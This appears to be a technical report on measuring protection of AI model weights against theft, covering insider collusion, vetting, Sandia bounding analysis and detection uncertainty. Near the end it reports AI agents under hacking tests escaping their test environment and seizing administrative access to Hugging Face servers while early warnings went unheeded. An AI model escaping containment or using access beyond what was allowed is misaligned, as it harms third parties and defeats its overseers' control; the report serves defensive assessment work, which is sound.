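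The rule adds no dependable minutes to the timeline, but a theft now needs two corrupt people. Suppose n people can approve an operation, and each is independently a willing thief with probability q. Then

P(at least one thief) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

If one person in a thousand is a willing thief, the formulas give these results.

| People who can approve | Chance of at least one thief | Chance of at least two thieves |
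|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 500 | 39% | 9.0% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the chance that enough thieves are present by a factor of about 40 in a group of 50 people, but only about 4 in a group of 500. Shrinking the group is at least as useful as requiring the second approval, and doing both works best.

The table overstates the protection from the two-person rule because it assumes that an honest colleague always refuses. Suppose honest colleagues approve a false request 30% of the time. With 50 people, the chance of a successful theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.5%, and more than nine-tenths of that 1.5% comes from a single thief with a careless colleague. The IAEA warns that the rule fails when the pair become complacent, for instance through long friendship, and recommends rotating the pairs. Both people also need enough training to recognize an unauthorized action. The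 approval system should pick the second person, because a thief who can choose will ask someone who approves requests without reading them.

The chances may not be independent either. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee knows which colleague it needs next, and the first recruit can tell it which colleagues are in debt. A group of 50 contains 1,225 possible pairs, and the IAEA says that so many combinations make it hard to develop enough collusion scenarios. It suggests instead evaluating the measures that prevent collusion, such as separating duties.

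An assessor can find the smallest number of cooperating insiders needed for any route to the weights, much as Wang and colleagues count exploits. Requiring two approvals gives a count of two only if no single administrator can change the approval rule, create a second account or read a backup. If an administrator can do any of these alone, the count is one, however many approvals the normal route requires.

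### Vetting and its limits

The draft standard sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances.

| Level | Extra vetting | Obligations the level introduces |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | None beyond the form and basic checks | Non-disclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
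| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Acknowledgement of two-person approval, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews with the person and their references | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure rooms without an escort. Monitoring also intensifies at higher levels, from periodic criminal-record checks to closely observing what custodians do on the protected systems.

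Vetting lowers q, the share of willing thieves, but doesn't change the timeline. If it halves q in a group of 50, the chance of at least one willing thief falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, and the chance of at least two falls from 0.12% to 0.03%. Vetting therefore reduces the risk by a larger proportion where the site already requires two people. Obligations such as limits on second jobs depend on honest reporting. Such a limit would have covered Ding's work with two other companies, but he kept it secret.

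Thiergart and colleagues' draft lists as an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to stop the most capable states. A company can't simply request government clearances for its employees. According to RAND, a US agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for their job, and a commercial developer's model weights are not normally classified. The draft mentions classified contracts, information sharing and new legislation as ways governments could help. It also leaves open how to screen staff who aren't US citizens, and how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws.

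A developer's security commitment may not settle the matter, because it may not cover every kind of insider. A commitment to protection equivalent to RAND's SL3, for example, covers an employee with a grudge but offers little assurance about one recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The SL5 draft includes insiders in its threat model. An assessor should check whether a commitment's list of attackers includes employees, contractors and people working for a state, and whether the definitions or footnotes exclude any of them. If any of these groups is left out, the assessor still has to calculate the route for such an insider, counting no delay at the barriers that person can normally pass.

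## Recalculating the total with barriers removed

Once the assessor knows which delays and detection probabilities an exploit, a stolen login or an insider eliminates, they can set those values to zero and rerun the calculation.

In the mid-2000s, engineers at Sandia worked out how to do this for sites where computers run the locks, cameras and alarms. *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, by Wyss, Sholander and colleagues, assumes that an attacker who controls a computer also controls all the equipment connected to it. The analyst removes that equipment from the model and carries out an ordinary analysis of the rest. The engineers had in mind intruders who hack the alarm system before breaking in, but the calculation is the same when the whole theft takes place on a network.

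### The procedure

For a weight store, the steps are:

1. List every exploit, account and person the attacker might have. Next to each, write down all the barriers it opens, including those that share software or accept the same sign-on.
2. Set the delay at those barriers to zero, or to the few minutes of work that remain.
3. Set the detection probability to zero wherever the attacker controls the sensor or something the alarm depends on.
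4. Lengthen the response time if the attacker can slow the defenders down, for example through an insider on the response team.
5. Recalculate every route to the weights.
6. Keep the lowest result, and note which route and which removal produced it.
7. Repeat with two items from the list at once, then three.

Analysts can easily remove too little delay in the first step. In the five-barrier network, an exploit for the gateway removes 30 minutes if it defeats only the gateway, but 180 if the attacker uses it to capture a session that the broker and the weight store also accept.

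A similar mistake is possible in the third step. DePoy, Phelan and colleagues (2006), in *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology*, enter zero if the hacked computer controls either the detection or the assessment of the alarm. A door sensor on its own wire may still work, but a guard who checks its alarm on cameras the attacker controls can be shown an empty corridor. A weight store has the same weakness if an alert about unusual file access goes to a screen where the attacker can close it with a stolen administrator account.

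The fifth step should include routes that start inside the building. DePoy and colleagues distinguish four types of attack: purely physical, purely cyber, a hack that makes a break-in easier, and a break-in that gets the attacker to a computer. They need no special mathematics for the last type, because the attacker must succeed at the physical part before starting on the network part. Only the attack most likely to succeed counts toward the site's risk.

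The last step takes the most work. Ten items on the list give 175 combinations of up to three, and each requires a fresh analysis of every route. Software can do this. A Sandia National Laboratories training program that Snell describes in *Path ANalysis* generates every route through a site, applies EASI to each and keeps the one with the lowest probability of interruption. Another Sandia tool, PathTrace, finds the most vulnerable, quickest and stealthiest routes.

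### A building with two hacked networks

Gordon and Wyss tried the method on their facility with a fence, a portal and a vault. With a 30-minute response and everything working, the probability of interruption is 0.215. They then supposed that two computer networks control parts of the protection. Network 1 controls the fence's sensor and delay. Network 2 controls the sensors at the portal and the vault, but not the delay at either.

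The last row of the table is an extra calculation for an attacker who can open the portal instantly but can't switch off any sensor.

| What the attacker removes | Chance that some sensor detects the attack | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.895 | 0.215 |
| Fence delay and fence sensor (network 1) | 0.850 | 0.093 |
| Portal and vault sensors (network 2) | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Everything that either network controls | 0 | 0.000 |
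| Portal delay only | 0.895 | 0.01 |

Losing network 1 removes only one minute of delay. Losing its fence sensor matters more, because an alarm there gave the defenders an even chance of arriving in time. Without it, the earliest possible alarm is at the portal, with 19 minutes left. Network 2 controls two sensors, including the best one on the site, but their alarms usually came too late. With network 2 lost, the fence sensor still contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.150.

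Removing the portal's 20-minute delay is far worse than either. An alarm at the fence now leaves 1 + 9 = 10 minutes, 20 less than the mean response time. The chance that the defenders arrive in time is about 0.017, so the fence contributes 0.3 × 0.017, or 0.005. An alarm at the portal leaves 9 minutes, which lowers the chance to about 0.013, so the portal contributes 0.49 × 0.013, or 0.006. The total is about 0.01, although the sensors still detect nine attackers in ten.

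More recent modelling at Sandia showed a similar pattern. Moosir (2024), in *Cyber-Physical Blended Attacks*, simulated attacks on a small reactor site in which malware disables parts of the protection system. Losing door, microwave or vibration sensors had minimal impact on the attack, and losing cameras had a moderate one. Losing the vehicle barriers, which provide delay, or the remotely operated weapons, which are part of the response, had a severe impact. The slides give no numbers for these effects.

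Detection can matter more at other sites. Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza (2022), in *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system under a cyber-physical attack*, modelled an invented research reactor with 36 routes to the target and a response time of 150 seconds. They rated the site by its worst route, where the defenders stopped the attack with probability 0.90. They then assumed a hacker had compromised the cameras around the reactor area, which cut the detection probability at its double fence from 0.8 to 0.02. The rating fell to 0.54, although the delays and response time stayed the same.

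The reactor's double fence comes before the critical detection point, so most alarms there are early enough to be useful. With the cameras gone, the site depends on its other useful sensors, which the two ratings imply miss the attackers about 45% of the time. At Gordon and Wyss's facility the sensors were adequate and the delay was short, so losing delay did the most harm. An assessor can't know in advance which type of site they have, so they should test both removing sensors and removing delay.

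### The chance that the hack succeeds

So far the calculation has taken the hack for granted. Gordon and Wyss's full method, which they call the bounding analysis approach, also includes the chance that it fails. The attacker has to defeat the network's defences and then what remains of the physical protection, so

P(E) = 1 − (1 − P(EP)) × (1 − P(EC))

P(E) is the probability that the site stops the attack. P(EP) is the probability that the physical protection stops it with the barriers removed. In this example, P(EP) is the probability of interruption from the table. P(EC) is the probability that the network's defences keep the hacker out. For example, if network 1 keeps out a quarter of hackers, P(E) for an attack through that network is 1 − (0.907 × 0.75) = 0.320.

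Gordon and Wyss assumed that network 2 is harder to hack than network 1, and that hacking both is harder still. The table gives the results of their formulas for two probabilities that network 1 withstands hacking.

| Type of attack | Hack certain to succeed | Network 1 holds 10% of the time | Network 1 holds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hacking | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Through network 1 | 0.093 | 0.184 | 0.320 |
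| Through network 2 | 0.150 | 0.487 | 0.573 |
| Through both | 0.000 | 0.457 | 0.623 |
| Worst for the defenders | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.215 |

The attacker does best to hack network 1 first if its defences hold less than about 13% of the time. Above that, the attacker does better to climb the fence without hacking anything. Gordon and Wyss concluded that a site gains little from protecting its networks while its physical security is poor, or the reverse.

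The 0.215 in the last column overstates the defenders' chances. The formula treats a failed hack as the end of the attack, but Wyss and colleagues point out that the attacker can still try a simple break-in. Gordon and Wyss also assume that the attacker knows whether the hack worked before approaching the fence. Suppose the attacker tries to hack network 1, then crosses the fence with its sensor off if the hack works and tries a simple break-in if it fails. If the failed hack raises no alarm, the defenders stop this attacker with probability 0.75 × 0.093 + 0.25 × 0.215, or about 0.12.

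The values of P(EC) are also hard to justify. Gordon and Wyss chose theirs arbitrarily to see how the results behaved. For two of their five starting values, their first equation made hacking both networks easier than hacking network 2 alone, so they had to replace the equation.

DePoy and colleagues tried to do better by having experts compare six classes of attacker with the strength of each login, firewall and monitoring system on a route. In their example, a small commercial network has a probability between 0.12 and 0.68 of stopping the second most capable class. If network 1 had that range, P(E) for an attack through it would be between 0.20 and 0.71. By the experts' values, the commercial network has no chance of stopping the most capable class.

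With P(EC) at zero, the formula reduces to P(E) = P(EP), and the results in the first column are final. This is the right setting for a weight store whose owner worries about leading state hacking groups. If such a group has the right exploit, the defenders gain nothing from the chance that it might not have had one. Assuming success also avoids the error about failed hacks, because no hack fails in the calculation.

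For a less capable attacker, the assessor can present the figure that assumes certain compromise next to one that includes P(EC), and cite the source of the P(EC) estimate. If the site passes only when P(EC) is included, its safety depends on that estimate.

### Why averaging misleads

Gordon and Wyss compared the bounding analysis with the simpler expected value approach, which reduces a barrier's delay instead of removing it. The analyst multiplies every delay and detection probability that a network controls by the chance that the network's defences hold, then runs EASI once with the reduced values. If network 1 holds 25% of the time, the fence sensor's detection probability falls from 0.3 to 0.075 and the fence's delay from 60 seconds to 15. EASI then gives a probability of interruption of about 0.12.

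That figure is close to the right one for an attacker who breaks in whether or not the hack works, but only because the fence's delay is so short. Averaging gives misleading results when the hack could remove a long delay, because whether the defenders win depends on a threshold.

Suppose a single barrier stands between the alarm and the target. It takes 120 minutes to get through, but half of all attackers have a login that opens it at once. The average delay is therefore 60 minutes, although no attacker faces that delay. With a 50-minute response, the barrier passes the test on its average, yet half of the attackers get through with no delay and reach the target. With a 70-minute response, the barrier fails the test, although it still stops half of the attackers. The average can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the assessor can't tell which from the average alone.

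The bounding analysis gives the right answer in both cases. With the barrier removed, P(EP) is 0, and the login fails to open the barrier half the time, so P(E) = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If the attacker is known to have the login, P(E) is 0.

EASI's bell curves make the probability of interruption change gradually around the threshold, but averaging the delay can still give the wrong answer. With a 15-minute response, the probability of interruption at Gordon and Wyss's facility is about 0.66 with the portal's delay and 0.11 if a stolen badge removes that delay but leaves the sensor working. If attackers have the badge half the time, the overall probability is about 0.39. An analyst who enters the average delay of 10 minutes gets 0.45, which is higher than the overall probability and about four times the probability for an attacker with the badge.

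DePoy and colleagues report that the project abandoned the expected value approach because of its "undesirable characteristics". The bounding analysis took more work, but its results were easier to explain to analysts and customers. Gordon and Wyss preferred it mainly because it shows what happens when an element is gone, so a site can find out which elements matter most. The expected value approach can't show when an attacker would do better not to hack, because it only ever lowers the values for attacks that involve hacking. Gordon and Wyss advise against mixing the two methods when comparing sites.

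Averaging over routes causes a similar error. Wyss (2009), in *Quantifying the Degree of Balance in Physical Protection Systems*, notes that a site could improve its average by including more routes that no attacker would want. Suppose a site has two routes, on which the defenders stop the attacker with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If the analyst adds eight routes at 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.86, but an attacker who picks the best route still succeeds four times in five.

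Rating a site by its weakest route, as Sandia National Laboratories does, avoids this error. Averages are still useful for measuring balance, meaning how similar the most attractive routes are in difficulty. Wyss recommends weighting the most attractive routes most heavily. An assessor of a weight store can get most of the benefit by listing the five or six weakest routes next to the rating, because fixing the weakest route raises the rating only to the level of the next weakest.

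The assessor also has to find the worst route again after each removal. Suppose route A has two barriers of 50 minutes each, route B has a single barrier of 120 minutes, and the response takes 40 minutes. With all barriers working, A is the worst route, at 100 minutes. If the attacker has an exploit for any one barrier, A still has 50 minutes of delay, which exceeds the response time, but B has none. An assessor who removed a barrier only from the original worst route would wrongly conclude that the site could survive one exploit.

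### The five-barrier network again

The five-barrier network has one route, with delays of 30 minutes at the gateway, 60 at the internal firewall, 90 at the broker, 60 at the weight store and 120 for copying. The response takes 180 minutes. The next table assumes that an alarm sounds at the attacker's first step, that the four barriers before copying run unrelated software, and that an exploit yields no logins. The percentages come from EASI, with standard deviations of 30%.

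| What the attacker has | Timeline total (minutes) | Chance that the response arrives in time | When the alarm has to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 99% | Before the weight store |
| The worst single exploit (broker) | 270 | 90% | Before the broker |
| The worst two exploits | 210 | 67% | At the gateway |
| The worst three exploits | 150 | 32% | No alarm is early enough |
| One sign-on account valid at the gateway, broker and store | 180 | 50% | No alarm is early enough |
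| An insider with normal access to the weight store | 120 | 18% | No alarm is early enough |

With fixed times, the network passes the test against an attacker with any two exploits. It fails against three of the four possible sets of three exploits. It passes against the fourth set, which leaves the broker's delay in place and keeps 210 minutes on the timeline.

The sign-on account shortens the total more than two exploits do because it opens three barriers at once. The remaining steps, entering the internal network and copying, take 180 minutes, which equals the response time. If the attacker also has an exploit for the internal firewall, the total falls to 120 minutes, the same as for the insider.

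The network's owner can use the deadline in the last column to decide where to put sensors. Even with no barriers removed, an alarm at the fourth barrier, the weight store, comes too late, and removing barriers can only reduce the time left. An alarm therefore has to come before the attacker reaches the fourth barrier, whatever exploits, credentials or insiders the attacker has. Each removal tends to move the deadline earlier.

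This limits the value of an alert based on who reads the weight files, which may be the only alarm a perfect credential sets off. The alert comes when copying starts, with 120 minutes left, which is an hour too late for a 180-minute response.

Testing one removal at a time can make a barrier look unimportant when it isn't. Gordon and Wyss suggest that a site can avoid spending more on protecting an element if removing it doesn't affect the result. The gateway seems to meet that test, since the total without it is still 330 minutes. But if the attacker has exploits for the broker and the weight store, the total stays above 180 minutes only because of the gateway's 30 minutes. The assessor should test combinations of removals before deciding which barriers need no more spending.

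### The objection that every system fails

Any network fails if the assessor removes enough barriers, but the assessor can still compare networks by how many barriers must be removed before each one fails. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for unknown software flaws, ranking networks by how many different flaws an attacker needs. They were answering the argument that nobody can measure security until every flaw has been fixed, when nobody would need the measurement.

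The same answer works for a timeline. The assessor counts how many independent removals a network can withstand, which is the largest number r such that

timeline total after any r removals > response time

For exploits against the five-barrier network, r is 2, so three well-chosen exploits can beat the response. Wang and colleagues' count for this network is 4. The timeline count is stricter because the attacker only has to open enough barriers instantly to finish before the defenders arrive, not all of them.

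The count separates designs that a timeline total would rate the same, or in the wrong order.

| Design | Timeline total (minutes) | Exploits it can withstand | Withstands one stolen sign-on account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 360 | 2 | No |
| Gateway and internal firewall share software | 360 | 1 | No |
| Each barrier has its own login | 360 | 2 | Yes |
| Response cut to 140 minutes | 360 | 3 | Yes |
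| Eight barriers of 20 minutes each before copying | 280 | 4 | Only if it opens four barriers or fewer |

When the gateway and the firewall share software, one exploit opens both and a second opens the broker, which leaves 180 minutes. The design with eight small barriers has the shortest total but withstands the most exploits, because losing any one barrier removes at most 20 minutes. This holds only if the eight barriers run unrelated software, which would be expensive to build and difficult to maintain.

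None of these designs withstands the insider at the weight store, who faces 120 minutes of copying in every row. Moosir warns generally that one cyber attack could make a whole system useless if the system depends on any single component. In the terms used here, such a system has r = 0.

The removals in a count have to be independent, meaning that getting one doesn't give the attacker another. An administrator who joins the attack and lends the thief a session counts as one removal, even if together they open several barriers. The count also treats all removals as equally hard to obtain, but a working login may sell for a few hundred dollars, while an exploit for an unusual encryptor may take a specialist team months to develop. Separate counts for exploits, accounts and insiders are more informative than one combined number.

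The owner then has to decide how many removals the network should withstand. If the assessor assumes a leading state has four exploits, as in Stuxnet, the original network fails with 120 minutes of delay left, and the eight-barrier design passes with 200. Either result holds only if an alarm sounds at the attacker's first step and somebody acts on it.

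## Estimating interruption when detection probabilities are unknown

No assessor can promise an alarm at the attacker's first step, because nobody knows the detection probabilities on a computer network.

In the five-barrier network with nothing compromised, only an alarm at the gateway, the internal firewall or the broker comes early enough. Suppose each of the first three barriers detects the attacker with probability p, independently of the others. All three miss with probability (1 − p)³, so

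P(timely detection) = 1 − (1 − p)³

| Detection probability at each barrier (p) | Timely detection if independent | Lowest possible without independence | Highest possible without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An expert could defend any of these values of p. PACRAT's notional table assigns 0.25 to two-factor authentication, and the earlier example of a rule for unusual logins came to 0.05. The estimated chance of catching an intruder in time on the same network could therefore be one in seven or seven in eight, depending on the value chosen.

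Other inputs matter much less than the detection probabilities. With p at 0.25 for all five barriers, replacing the fixed times with EASI's normal distributions changes the probability of interruption from 0.58 to 0.62. Cutting the response time to 140 minutes also makes an alarm at the weight store timely, which raises the fixed-time result to 0.68. Estimating the detection probabilities carefully is therefore a better use of an assessor's time than refining the delays.

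### One act that silences several alarms

The last two columns of the table drop the assumption of independence. Whatever the connection between three sensors, the chance that at least one detects the attacker has these limits:

largest of p₁, p₂, p₃ ≤ P(timely detection) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ (or 1, if the sum is larger)

The lower limit applies when the sensors all catch the same attackers. If one attacker in four is careless and sets off all three sensors, while the rest set off none, the detection probability is 0.25 for each sensor and for all three combined. The upper limit applies when each sensor catches different attackers. If a quarter of attackers trip only the gateway alarm, another quarter only the firewall alarm and another only the broker alarm, the three together catch 75% of attackers.

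Networks tend towards the lower limit because alarms share equipment. If all three depend on one log server, an attacker who stops that server at the start silences all of them. Let d be the chance that the attacker can do this. Then

P(timely detection) = (1 − d) × (1 − (1 − p)³)

where p is now the detection probability while the logs still work. With d and p both at 0.5, each sensor catches a quarter of all attackers, as in the middle row of the table, but timely detection is 0.44 instead of 0.58. Even perfect sensors could not raise it above 0.5.

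The assessor should also find the earliest step at which an attacker could stop the logs. If the log server is reachable only from inside the internal network, the gateway and firewall alarms can detect an attacker before the logs can be stopped. If p is 0.5, the probability of timely detection is then at least 0.75, even if every attacker later stops the logs.

### Why nobody has the numbers

The closest published figure to a detection probability is dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being discovered. In the five-barrier network, the alarm has to come in the first 180 of the attacker's 360 minutes. If discovery were equally likely at every moment, the 14-day median dwell time for 2025 would give a 0.6% chance of discovery in those three hours, and the 122-day median for espionage would give 0.07%.

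Both results could be far off. They may be too high, because dwell times cover only the intrusions that somebody found. If 60 of every 100 intrusions are never found, the typical intrusion goes undiscovered, however quickly victims find the other 40. The results may also be too low, because a weight store should have better monitoring than an ordinary company, and breaking in can be easier to detect than staying inside.

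Mandiant's breakdown of how victims learned of intrusions has the same gap. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 investigations, but that share includes discoveries made after the attackers had taken what they wanted. An outside party told the victims in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%. In ransomware cases, where the attacker wants payment, the attackers announced themselves in 44%.

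Detection probability also depends on which techniques the attacker chooses. Kutscher reports that skilled espionage groups and insiders work through unmonitored edge devices and the network's built-in functions. A sensor that detects most techniques may detect none of the ones these attackers use. In that case, its average detection rate across all techniques is the wrong value to use in the estimate.

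Test results also go out of date. A rule that flags logins at odd hours may work well in a spring test but become useless by autumn if the company has since given its staff coding agents that log in all night.

### What red-team exercises found

A red team attacks an organization with its permission. Red team exercises avoid the main defect of dwell times because the testers know about every attack, including those the defenders missed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs these exercises to assess detection and response, and its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the teams as simulating real malicious operations.

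CISA (2023) describes a red team exercise carried out the previous year at the request of a large critical infrastructure organization. The team gained lasting access and moved between the organization's separate sites. According to OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure*, the team reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. Login prompts for a second factor kept it out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time before it could complete its plan for another. The organization had a mature security programme but detected nothing during the exercise, even when the team tried to provoke a response, so the detection probability was in effect zero even though two barriers held or caused delay.

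CISA (2024) describes an exercise in which a team imitated an attacker at a US federal agency, then reviewed with the agency's staff what they had missed. The agency had not collected, kept or analysed its logs effectively, and bureaucracy and scattered teams slowed its defenders. Its alarms were based on "known-bad" signs, meaning traces of attacks already catalogued, so other techniques got past them. During the review, CISA proposed alarms based on an attacker's behaviour instead of particular tools. It also recommended recording what normal traffic, programs and logins look like, and allowing only those. Such a rule could catch a new technique, though an assessor should expect more false alarms.

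The newest results, from August 2026, cover two critical infrastructure organizations. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, security staff at one stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes. Staff at the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue, which counts as a failure to detect.

CISA eventually took full control of both networks, but at the stronger organization this came after the test had resumed with the attacker assumed to be already inside. Quick detection at the entrance is therefore weak evidence about detection further in, and an assessor should not use the same detection probability p for every barrier without a reason.

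One of these three critical infrastructure organizations stopped the testers, but three trials are too few to give a useful estimate of how often defenders stop a capable intruder. The 95% confidence interval for one success in three runs from about 1% to 91%. The organizations also differ from each other and from an AI developer, and the testers worked to a deadline that a state hacking group would not have.

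### What Hugging Face noticed, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, so its servers hold the weights of many models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies then published what they had noticed and when.

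According to OpenAI, its agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. The agents went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The defenders took about two days to notice and act, several times as long as the agents took to gain control.

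A system that uses a language model to sort security alerts raised the alarm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. noze identifies missing correlation as the failure, saying that several layers of monitoring had produced signals but nobody had raised their priority, so the defenders had no overall picture during the attack. Both accounts can be right if the correlation came late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

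The sensors worked and would have passed a test of the sensors alone, but their signal was slow to reach a person who would act on it. The intruder had also scrambled its traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

The case also shows how strongly the steps of an attack can depend on each other. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder, of which 11,569 fell on that Saturday and Sunday. If only a tenth of the weekend's actions touched Hugging Face's own systems, and each independently had a 1% chance of causing an alarm that someone acted on, the chance of getting through the weekend without such an alarm would be about 1 in 100,000. But the actions were not independent. Whatever kept the first alert from reaching a responder also held back the later ones, so for estimating detection, the weekend is closer to one trial than to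 a thousand.

OpenAI had its own signals on its side of the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules | Agents kept finding ways out |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan for open network services | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test run |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of a server that agents had overloaded | Staff found that agents controlled the server, took it offline and revoked credentials, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
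| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Activity on OpenAI's own systems caused the last alert, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the intruder. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also concludes that prevention, detection and mitigation have to be independent of one another.

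How many of these alerts count as detection depends on the definition. A person saw something from all four, and two led staff to shut something down. Only the last led staff to stop the tests and block them from running again. An assessor who asks a company how often its alarms work should also ask which of these outcomes it is counting.

### Entering ranges

The simplest remedy is to use the lowest and highest defensible values for each detection probability. The probability of timely detection rises with each of them, so the assessor needs to run the calculation only twice. If the detection probabilities at all three barriers lie between 0.05 and 0.5, the probability of timely detection is between 0.14 and 0.88 assuming independence, and between 0.05 and 1 without that assumption.

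A range that wide does not support a safety claim, but the owner can use it to decide what to test. Suppose tests narrow the gateway's detection probability to between 0.4 and 0.5 while the other ranges stay the same. If detections are independent, the probability of interruption is then between 0.46 and 0.88. Without assuming independence, its minimum rises from 0.05 to 0.4.

When detection probabilities are given as ranges, each sensor still needs a single value throughout the EASI formula, because its probability appears in several terms. A sensor's detection probability A increases its own term, while 1 − A reduces every later term. If A ranges from 0.05 to 0.5, picking the most favourable value separately in each place means using 0.5 for A and 0.95 for 1 − A. For three such sensors, that gives 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95² × 0.5 = 1.43, which is impossible for a probability.

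### Belief and plausibility

DePoy and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which, unlike a range, distinguishes values that experts consider likely from values they only can't exclude. They thought there was too little information about cyber defences to justify ordinary probabilities.

An expert spreads a total weight of 1 over intervals, which may overlap. In DePoy and colleagues' example, a quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the expert puts weight 0.20 on the interval from 0 to 10, 0.35 on 2 to 25, and 0.45 on 82 to 100. The analyst then calculates a lower and an upper bound on how strongly this evidence supports a value above 15. The lower bound, called belief, is the total weight on intervals that lie entirely above 15, which is 0.45. The upper bound, called plausibility, is the total weight on intervals that lie at least partly above 15, which is 0.35 + 0.45 =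 0.80. With enough information for an ordinary probability, the two bounds would be equal.

In the five-barrier network, suppose an expert thinks that each of the three timely sensors has either a poor chance of detecting a given attacker, between 0 and 0.1, or a moderate one, between 0.1 and 0.5, and puts half the weight on each interval. If the sensors are independent, the possible combinations are as follows.

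| Sensors with a moderate chance | Weight | Timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0 to 0.27 |
| One | 0.375 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Two | 0.375 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Three | 0.125 | 0.27 to 0.88 |

The owner asks whether the network will detect an intruder in time more often than not. No row's interval lies entirely above 0.5, so the belief is 0. The intervals in the last three rows lie partly above 0.5, so the plausibility is 0.875. The evidence does not support a yes answer, but it does not rule one out.

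When an analyst knows nothing about the sensors, evidence theory puts all the weight on the interval from 0 to 1, and the result for timely detection is also 0 to 1. Ordinary probability could be badly misleading here. If the analyst treats every detection probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average is 0.5 for each sensor and the calculated probability of timely detection is 0.88, which seems good even though nobody has examined the network.

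*Evidence-Based Techniques for Evaluating Cyber Protection Systems for Critical Infrastructures* (Darby, Phelan and colleagues, 2006) gives the full results for DePoy and colleagues' small example network. The network controls industrial equipment and connects to a business network, a partner company's network and the internet.

| Attacker class (I is the most capable) | Chance that the defences hold | Easiest route for the attacker |
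|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | Through the partner |
| II | 0.12 to 0.68 | Through the business network |
| III | 0.70 to 0.98 | Through the business network |
| IV | 0.90 to 1.00 | Through the partner, then the business network |
| V | 0.97 to 1.00 | Through the partner, then the business network |
| VI | 1 | None |

The range is widest for class II, where better data would help most. The zero for class I comes from the experts' tables, which are based on the assumption that this class always defeats every measure, and is not a finding about this network.

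The method still relies on experts for the weights, and the standard way of combining several sensors still assumes that they are independent. An assessor can use the method alongside ordinary probabilities, because these are a special case of belief and plausibility. DePoy and colleagues did this for sites with both kinds of protection, since they considered physical security well enough understood for ordinary probabilities. For a weight store, an assessor could model the response time as a bell curve based on drills and keep the detection probabilities as weighted intervals.

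### Separating chance from ignorance

Some uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether an analyst is at the desk when the alert arrives, and some comes from what the evaluator doesn't know, such as whether the attacker knows which actions set off the alarm. More drills give a better estimate of how often the analyst is at the desk, but they don't show what a particular attacker knows.

Darby, Berry and Brooks, in *Capturing the uncertainty in adversary attack simulations*, built this distinction into their calculation of the probability of interruption. They treat detection and delay times as random and sample them from probability distributions. They treat the attacker's resources, including equipment, training and knowledge of the security system, as uncertain for lack of knowledge. They note that most evaluations had assumed an attacker with very high resources, which makes the results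 more cautious.

On a network, much of the detection probability reflects ignorance about the attacker rather than chance, because an automatic rule rarely responds differently to the same technique. A probability of 0.25 for such a rule mostly means that it detects a quarter of the techniques an attacker might use. The assessor can therefore calculate a separate result for each assumption about the attacker and present the results side by side.

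| What the attacker knows or can do | Detection at each of the three barriers | Timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know what sets off the alarms | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Has rehearsed against the same monitoring product | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Can stop the shared log server at the start | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the three rows gives 0.34, which does not describe any of these attackers. Separate rows let an owner decide which attacker the network has to withstand, and show that the attackers in the second and last rows require different remedies.

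### What a test can prove

Testing can replace some of these guesses. If a sensor catches a red team's attack in all 30 of 30 trials, its true miss rate is probably low but not necessarily zero. The highest miss rate m that is still consistent with n detections in n trials, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

A sensor with a miss rate above m would have passed every trial less than 5% of the time.

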